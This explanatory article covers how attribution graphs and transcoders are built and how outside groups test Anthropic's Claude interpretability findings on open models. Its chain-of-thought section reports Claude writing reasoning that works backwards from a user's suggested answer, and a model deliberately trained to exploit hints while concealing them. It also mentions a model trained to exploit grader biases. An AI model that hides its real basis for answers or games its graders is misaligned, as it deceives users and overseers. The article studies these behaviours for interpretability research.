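# Independent tests of attribution-graph findings about language models

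## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model takes from a particular prompt to the next word it produces. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in March 2025 in two companion papers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method and tested it on a small research model with 18 layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. They concluded, among other things, that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it, and that it answers some questions by first working out an intermediate fact.

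Anthropic keeps Claude's weights (the learned numbers that define the model) private, so nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments. But outsiders can build the same kind of graph for models with public weights, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and check whether similar steps appear there and hold up when tested. Judging these checks requires knowing how a graph is built, because it describes a simplified stand-in for the model, and researchers make several choices when they construct that stand-in.

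### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector; they add to it. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h$ for the residual stream, layer $\ell$ computes

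$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added to it. Attribution graphs depend on this, because a sum can be separated into the contributions of each part.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes a pattern of weights that sets how much a position draws on each earlier position, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. Computing the pattern is non-linear, but once the pattern is fixed, moving the information is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the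 MLP's neurons. Models also contain normalisation steps, which divide the stream by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Most neurons make poor units for a diagram because they are hard to interpret. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks that re-express the model's activity in terms of features. Each feature is a direction that the auxiliary network has learned, and it is active on few inputs and usually tracks one recognisable concept.

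To find out which concept a feature represents, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) instead calculated which input tokens would activate a given feature most in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. Most labels rest on looser judgement. Even in addition, where they could later check every case, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features by relying on text examples alone. They labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

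### Transcoders

The auxiliary network behind an attribution graph is a transcoder. It learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input by way of a small number of active features. If $h$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

In the first step, encoding, the dot product of $h$ with each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which is one feature's encoder vector, measures how strongly the input points in the direction to which that feature responds. The function $f$ then sets negative or small values to zero, so most entries of $z$ are zero. In the second step, decoding, each active feature contributes its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), scaled by its activation, and the sum $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output.

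Training adjusts these matrices, while the language model itself stays fixed, to minimise

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes total feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. (Some transcoders drop the second term and allow only the $k$ strongest features to be active.) Without encouraging sparsity, there would be no reason to expect the features to be easier to interpret than neurons, but too much sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate. Transcoders are also much wider than the layers they imitate. The ones Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer.

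An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, has nearly the same architecture as a transcoder but reconstructs the activations it receives. It can list the concepts present at one point in the model, but the MLP between two such points still consists of neurons that are hard to interpret. A transcoder replaces that MLP. To check whether transcoder features are as interpretable as autoencoder features, Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the model Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature was. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

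The simplest arrangement trains one transcoder for each MLP layer, and each of its features writes only to the output of its own layer. This is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT. Anthropic instead used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer to which it writes, and the estimate for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

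$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The training procedure fits all layers jointly.

Anthropic chose the more complex cross-layer transcoder (CLT) over per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to make graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so the model has to keep rewriting a piece of information to stop later additions from drowning it out. A PLT represents each rewriting as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step PLT path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. On the 18-layer model, they found that the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Outside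 Anthropic, the advantage looks real but modest. In a joint survey on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers, from five organisations in all, report that CLTs generally beat PLTs of similar size on GPT-2, though not dramatically.

Training a CLT takes a lot of computation because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A less visible drawback is that a CLT feature can act across several layers at once, which the original model's MLPs cannot do. This raises the risk that the stand-in produces its results through different steps from the original model.

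### From the model to a stand-in

The first stand-in is the replacement model. Researchers run the language model as usual, but at every layer they discard the MLP's output and insert the transcoder's estimate. Attention operates normally. Small errors in one layer then become part of the input to the next, so they accumulate. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token agreed with the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. (They had restricted the set to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones.)

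The replacement model's output differs from the original model's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two changes. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output on that prompt minus the transcoder's estimate. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors constant at their values from the original model's run on the prompt.

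The result matches the original exactly at every layer and in its logits, but only on this one prompt. A different prompt needs new error terms and new attention patterns. Freezing also removes non-linear steps. With attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and the MLPs replaced, the only non-linear steps left are the features' activation functions. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is multiplication and addition, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to another.

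### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have no interpretation, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because the stand-in model does not explain where the errors come from. The outside tests measure how much influence enters graphs through error nodes.

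An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}.$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target features read. The source writes in the direction of its decoder vector, and the target responds to the direction of its encoder vector. The frozen Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that maps a vector written at the source's position and layer to what arrives at the target's. It adds up all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but excludes those through other MLPs, because effects that pass through a third feature get their own edges. The sum covers every layer to which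 a CLT feature writes before the target reads. A PLT feature writes to only one layer, so the edge is the product of the activation, decoder vector, Jacobian and encoder vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text.

As a toy example of how an edge's value is calculated, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and a PLT feature for "Dallas" is active with strength 4 at the token "Dallas". Its decoder vector is (1, 0.5), so it writes (4, 2) into the stream at that position. The target is a "Texas" feature several layers up, at the last token of the prompt. Because the two features are at different positions, only attention can carry the signal between them. Suppose one head links the positions with a frozen attention weight of 0.5, and its matrix keeps the first number unchanged and drops the second.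 The last token then receives 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2, 0). If the Texas feature's encoder vector is (1.5, −1), the edge has the value 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−1) = 3.

Now suppose the Texas feature has three other incoming edges, with values of 1 from a token embedding, 0.5 from an error node, and −1 from a feature that inhibits it. Ignoring biases, its input before the activation function is the sum of its incoming edges, 3 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.5. If its activation threshold is 1, the feature is active. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would fall to 0.5 and the Texas feature would be inactive. The graph thus implies a prediction about a change nobody has yet made. The prediction assumes that the attention weight would stay at 0.5, which it might not in the real model.

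A program computes all the edges into a target with a single backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen report that a whole graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The edge values are exact, given the frozen attention patterns and normalisation factors, but the graph does not show why the model attended where it did.

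### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and a pruning program cuts it down to what matters most for the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With $A$ now standing for the table of these rescaled edges, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

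$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output logits and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then does the same for edges, with a threshold of about 98%. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 55 nodes at the default threshold and 236 when they kept 95% of the influence. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, the ranking does not distinguish features that push against the answer from those that push towards it.

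The remaining graph is still too large to read, so an analyst groups features with a shared role into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in a different form or context. For this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the analyst treats them as one. In the finished diagram, supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed a supernode that promotes the corresponding initial, and these lead to a supernode that promotes "DAG".

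Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. Grouping relies on judgement more than any other step in the procedure. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their Michael Jordan supernode includes features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They argue that such features belong together because they share the aspect relevant to the prompt. That is reasonable, but a supernode's label can hide how varied its features are. As a safeguard in the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of any intervention.

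### Ablation, steering and activation patching

All the steps so far use the stand-in. To test a graph, researchers change something inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. They do this in three main ways, and not all of them test the same thing.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and then runs the rest of the model. If the answer changes, the component contributed to it. On the basketball prompt, the graph had two separate branches, one running from "plays" and "sport" and the other from the name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal while the other group of features changed comparatively little, as one would expect of parallel branches. An ablation that has no effect is harder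 to interpret, because the component may have contributed nothing or another part of the model may have made the same contribution.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, at a chosen strength. With a transcoder, the researcher picks new feature activations $z'$ to replace the original $z$, calculates the difference $W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$, and adds it to the output of the original MLP. This can suppress a feature below zero or inject one that was never active on the prompt. The direction can also come from the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, which doesn't require a transcoder. Anthropic's researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to shift the output, because setting them to zero did too little, and they often injected features at well above typical levels. A strong enough push may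 produce behaviour that the model would never show without steering, so a steering result needs a comparison. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied their candidate features by five on prompts where the model failed, and did the same to randomly selected features as a control.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. A researcher might run the model on the Michael Jordan prompt and on the same prompt with a golfer's name, then copy the residual stream at the name from the second run into the first and watch whether "basketball" gives way to "golf". Barez and colleagues write the effect as the difference in some measure $M$ of the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, between the ordinary run and the patched one:

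$$s = M(\text{ordinary run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

A patch inserts values that the model itself produces, so researchers don't have to choose an arbitrary strength. But it copies everything stored at that location, so it can show where the relevant information is without showing which feature holds it.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its contribution at each of them during a run could count the same effect twice. Anthropic avoids this with constrained patching, which calculates the altered MLP outputs in advance, holds them fixed over a range of layers, and lets the model respond freely only after that range (with attention patterns still frozen). But if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A within the range will lower B almost automatically, since the edge was calculated from the same fixed quantities. The drop in B is therefore little evidence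 that the edge is right. Only the indirect effects, from B to C and on to the output, can differ from what the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### Why a graph is a hypothesis

A graph is faithful if its intermediate steps are the ones the original model takes, rather than different steps that lead to the same output. Barez and colleagues describe a related but different test in the wider literature, where a set of components often counts as faithful if the behaviour fails without it and persists with it alone. The exact match between the local replacement model and the original is no evidence of faithfulness. If a transcoder's features were pure noise, the error terms would make up the whole difference between the noise and the true MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect.

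In that extreme case, the graph would consist largely of error nodes, which would warn the reader. A transcoder that reconstructs the MLP outputs well can mislead without such a warning, because it has learned to produce the right vectors on its training text, and more than one computation can do that. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve at a point, where the approximation matches the curve at that point but may differ from it elsewhere. In the PLT version of their graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT version does not show this interaction. If the original model contains it, the CLT graph is unfaithful on this point, even if its reconstruction is good.

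*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", applies the same distinction to measurement. It uses "reconstruction" for how closely a transcoder approximates an MLP's output and "replacement" for how well the whole stand-in approximates the model. On this view, replacement matters more for an explanation, because the stand-in should account for the behaviour on its own and react to a disturbance as the model does.

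Anthropic measured those reactions on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature (1 would mean identical order). The researchers then disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). But the discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. Graphs therefore seem fairly dependable about what happens a layer or two after a feature fires, and much less so about the long chains that make the findings about planning and multi-step reasoning interesting.

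Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests on individual case studies were also coarse. They usually altered whole supernodes rather than single features, looked mainly at whether other groups went up or down, and tried several ranges of layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and leave open how common those mechanisms are.

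Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph of how a model added 57 and 39 may not show how the model adds in general. When an outside group tests an open model such as Gemma or Qwen and fails to find a step that Anthropic reported, the original claim may be wrong, the group's transcoder may have missed the step, or the open model may have learned to do the task differently. A graph alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

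## Open tools and the findings outsiders have tried to check

Repeating Anthropic's experiments would require Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that the company trained for it, which has 30 million features. Both are private, and either would be of little use without the other, because a CLT's features correspond to directions in one particular model's residual stream. Anthropic put its finished graphs online in an interactive viewer, so readers can inspect the evidence behind each case, but they can't generate a graph for a new prompt or suppress a feature to see what happens. Prompting Claude returns only text, which is rarely enough to establish how the model produced it.

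Outsiders therefore test the claims on other models, and their results are only indirect evidence about Claude. Suppose a graph for Gemma has a Texas step between Dallas and Austin, and steering confirms it. This makes a Texas step in Claude more believable, since different companies trained the two models separately, but it doesn't confirm any particular feature or edge in Claude's graph. A failure to find the step would be even weaker evidence about Claude, since Lindsey and colleagues make no claim about other models, and a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to do the task. Repeated failures would, however, limit how general the mechanism could be.

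Flaws in the method carry over to Claude more directly, because Anthropic and the outside groups build their graphs in much the same way. If researchers find that a transcoder misrepresents a small model whose computation they know by other means, the Claude graphs could contain the same error, and nobody outside Anthropic could check for it.

### The software

Most outside work uses *circuit-tracer*, a free software library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). Given a model and its transcoders, the library computes the attribution graph for a prompt and displays it in the browser interface that Anthropic used. The user can then set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. The library's default pruning thresholds match Anthropic's. A graph for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 can be computed on the free tier of Google Colab.

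Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lets people generate graphs on a web page without installing anything. They pick a model and a set of transcoders, then type a prompt. By August 2025 visitors had generated more than 7,000 graphs, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint survey by five organisations. Reading a graph takes much longer than generating one. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced user, which may be why many checks rest on a handful of prompts.

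Two groups wrote their own code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Attribute, a library that builds graphs from CLTs. The interpretability company Goodfire built an internal version and described its use in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Goodfire tested the method on how GPT-2 chooses a number greater than another, which researchers had already worked out by other means.

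These tools need a trained transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The library trains CLTs across several chips, uses a language model to write feature descriptions, and then passes the CLT to circuit-tracer, which computes the graph. It therefore offers a separate way to train CLTs but not a separate check on how the graph is calculated.

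### Models with public transcoders

The choice of model depends on which transcoders exist. The table combines circuit-tracer's list of supported models, as of May 2026, with three other sources. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google's transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a test of the rhyme findings, lists CLTs that the company BlueLightAI made for two Qwen-3 models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small language models and CLTs for them.

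| Model family | Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) | Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M and 1B, with widths of 256k or 512k |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B, with 524,000 features |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.6B and 1.7B |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | none listed | 20B |
| Multilingual research models | none listed | 68M and 178M |

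*Sizes are numbers of parameters: M for million, B for billion.*

Even the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 has only a twelfth as many features as Anthropic's. Among the Gemma 3 models, only the two smallest have CLTs, so studying the 27-billion-parameter model requires PLTs, which tend to give longer graphs. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this difference on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where the CLT graph for a prompt about an acronym needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the Gemma 3 tools, it called coverage up to 27 billion parameters essential for studying behaviours that emerge only in larger models.

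Some of these PLTs are skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the MLP's input to its output so that the features only have to account for the rest of the output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) released a set for Llama 3.2 1B in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The evidence on whether the extra path improves graphs is mixed. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports better reconstruction on GPT-2 but generally no better graphs, while McDougall and colleagues saw an improvement on their Gemma prompt.

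An outsider who needs a CLT for another model can train one, but this takes considerable computing time and storage. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours, a small fraction of Anthropic's estimate for a larger CLT on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The run used 300 million tokens of text, and the model's activations on them would have filled about 20 terabytes, which compression cut to around 4. Harrasse and colleagues report using thousands of GPU-hours for their language models and CLTs together.

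### How independent the checks are

Many of these tools and tests have ties to Anthropic. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer as participants in the company's Fellows programme. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names their mentors as Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who were lead authors on the two Claude papers. Lindsey and Ameisen are also the first two authors on the joint survey. Hanna wrote the main study of rhyme planning in Qwen-3 with Ameisen, who works at Anthropic. Callum McDougall, first author on the Gemma Scope 2 paper, is also an author on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. But the multilingual study by Harrasse and colleagues and the chain-of-thought study by Singhal and Kumar, both described below, share no authors with the Claude papers.

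Shared authorship matters most where the method leaves room for judgement. Researchers have to choose the prompts, group the features, set the steering strength and decide what counts as a success, and those who developed the method may unintentionally make these choices in its favour. They also decide which results to publish. Shared authorship matters less for the accuracy of the reported numbers, because anyone can download Gemma or Qwen with its transcoders and repeat a published intervention. Outsiders can't do this with Claude.

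The joint survey seems candid about the method's limitations. It reports that error nodes often block the important paths, that the behaviours found in small models tend to be less interesting than Claude's, and that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's representations.

A study with no Anthropic author isn't necessarily fully independent. Harrasse and colleagues computed their graphs with circuit-tracer, followed Anthropic's guidelines for training cross-layer transcoders, and thank Hanna for advice. An error in circuit-tracer would affect their graphs as much as Hanna's. Checking results against Attribute or Goodfire's code is a better safeguard against programming mistakes, but those tools still rest on the assumption that transcoder features are the right units. Testing that assumption requires experiments without transcoders, such as activation patching or steering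 with directions taken straight from the model.

### Coverage of the ten investigations

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains ten investigations. The table lists them with the outside tests, including those with Anthropic co-authors. "Not searched" means we did not look for tests, so some may exist.

| Investigation of Claude | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | Gemma 2 2B (*The Circuits Research Landscape*) | "Texas" features lead to "Austin", alongside shortcuts |
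| Planning in poems | Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen); small open models (*Planning or Improvisation?*) | Planning emerges with scale in Qwen-3; a stress test examines the planning site on small models |
| Multilingual circuits | GPT-2-style models and Llama 3.2 1B (Harrasse and colleagues) | Shared features in the middle layers; switching the output language is harder |
| Addition | GPT-2, on comparing numbers (Goodfire) | Specialised heuristics, much like lookup features |
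| Medical diagnoses | Not searched | – |
| Entity recognition and hallucinations | Not searched | – |
| Refusals | Not searched | – |
| A jailbreak | Not searched | – |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Gemma 3 1B (Singhal and Kumar) | Traces of a trained-in deception; no test of Claude's backward path |
| Hidden goals | Not searched | – |

Earlier outside work gives some support to the finding on hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. They present this as corroborating Ferrando and colleagues, who had used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities that affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer.

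Testing the findings on refusals and jailbreaks requires suitable transcoders as well as a suitable model. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in transcoders they had trained only on pretraining text, so an outsider who used such a transcoder on a chat model could miss a refusal mechanism. Google fine-tuned a second version of every Gemma 3 transcoder on the chat model's own replies to users, which makes this test feasible on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The hidden-goals investigation is the hardest to repeat, because Anthropic studied a model specially trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader, rather than the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, and built a separate CLT with 10 million features for it.

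### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to study how it handles different languages. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for the idea of an antonym led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and promoted the right word in it. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The researchers then replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, which they had to inject at six times their normal strength, and Claude gave a synonym in the language of the original question. They concluded that the middle layers use largely the same features for every language, with English as the default for output.

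English also dominates the training data of many language models, so shared features may really be English features that the models use for other languages too. Outsiders can't vary Claude's training data, so Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four 12-layer models with GPT-2's design on web text that was 20, 50, 70 or 90% English, and four smaller 4-layer models on translated children's stories in the same proportions. A ninth model, with 12 layers, had no English in its training data. The researchers trained a CLT for each model and added Llama 3.2 1B as an outside comparison.

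They measured how multilingual each feature was by counting the text samples on which it was active in each language. If $p_l$ is the share of those samples that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy of the shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

A feature active only on German text scores 0, one equally active on German and French scores about 0.43, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1. The samples were balanced between languages, so a feature couldn't score low merely because they contained more English.

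In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. So did the model trained without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, which shows that shared features can form without English, at least in small models. The pattern also agrees with the results Lindsey and colleagues found on Claude using a different measure, the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation.

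Harrasse and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property". The pattern was absent from the 4-layer models, so depth matters. The training data also had some effect, since the overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English rose. The score also describes the CLT's features, not the model's activations directly. A CLT with a limited number of features may merge similar directions that the model keeps separate, which would make the model look more multilingual than it is. The replacement scores (the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node) were 0.75 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 25% of the influence unexplained.

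Switching the output language worked less cleanly in Harrasse and colleagues' models than in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's output language by replacing features in the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues found such early features only sometimes, for instance after an opening quotation mark. In their models, the output language depended mainly on a few features in the last layers, some of them active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Removing one language's late features and adding another's moved words in the new language well up the model's ranking, but to get exactly the right word, the researchers usually had to alter more features or try a range of strengths. This suggests that early language features aren't the general mechanism, though it doesn't contradict the Claude result, since the models are far smaller than Claude and the prompts differ.

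The study also looked at why the models did worse in other languages despite the shared features. Arabic words often reached the model in small fragments, which the first layers, up to layer 3, had to reassemble. When the researchers trained the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the CLT's features changed most in the late layers, where the model turns shared meanings into words of a particular language. On this account, the weak points are reading and producing words, while the shared middle layers work much as they do for English.

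### Unfaithful chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It is unfaithful if the model reached the answer in some other way. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't compute that cosine directly, and they told it that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude reported a cosine of 0.8, the value that would lead to 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from features for the suggested 4 and for the 5, so Claude had apparently worked backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing those features moved Claude away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning ended at those instead. On a problem that Claude could solve, which required the square root of 0.64, changing the suggestion didn't change the final answer.

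Singhal and Kumar (2026), in *Believe it or Not*, study a related behaviour that they deliberately trained into a model. They used reinforcement learning to make the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one. It never mentioned the hint and wrote plausible reasoning instead.

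The researchers then applied one of Google's public CLTs, trained to reproduce the original Gemma's MLP outputs, to the retrained model. They inferred that retraining had added new computation where the CLT reproduced the retrained model's activity poorly, which was mainly in layers 20 to 23. Two CLT features were active on every test prompt in the retrained model and on none in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism.

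Singhal and Kumar also compared correct hints with wrong ones. The pattern of added reconstruction error was nearly the same for both, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints regardless of their content, but the evidence is weaker than that. They acknowledge that the CLT can't distinguish reading hints from harmless changes in answer format, and that the hint-specific part of the signal is about ten times smaller than the total change from training. A format change would appear with both kinds of hint, so it could produce much of the correlation by itself. Training a second model to write in the same format, but without hints, would help separate the two effects.

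The experiment shows that a public CLT can locate where retraining changed a model. It has little bearing on the claim about Claude. That claim concerned a path from a suggested answer back to an invented intermediate step, in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to deceive in this way.

A study that did not use transcoders comes closer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families store a judgement of whether each answer option is correct, near the end of that option's text and before any reasoning begins. Steering along the direction that encodes this judgement made the models generate a chain of thought to support whichever answer the researchers had chosen. So in these models too, a conclusion can come first and shape the written reasoning. But the effect was less common on questions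 that need step-by-step mathematics, the kind on which Lindsey and colleagues found Claude working backwards.

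## What the graphs leave out: error nodes and attention

In the multilingual graphs that Harrasse and colleagues built, 20% to 25% of the influence on the output came from error nodes and so was unexplained. Every attribution graph leaves some influence unexplained in this way. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't show how the model formed them, and nothing in the diagram marks this omission. Either gap can hide a step that an independent researcher is looking for.

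### Where reconstruction error comes from

A transcoder has a fixed number of features and uses only a few of them on any one token. Reconstruction error is the part of the MLP's output that those few features don't reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues call it "dark matter" and say it arises partly because even their largest transcoders have too few features to cover every concept a model might represent. Their 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even with 235 features active, so the Claude graphs rest on a rougher approximation than the one Anthropic tested most thoroughly.

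The error varies across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. When they allowed ten active features in every layer, the CLT left 5% to 12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Each doubling of the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%, so halving it would take roughly 76 times as many features, if the trend held that far.

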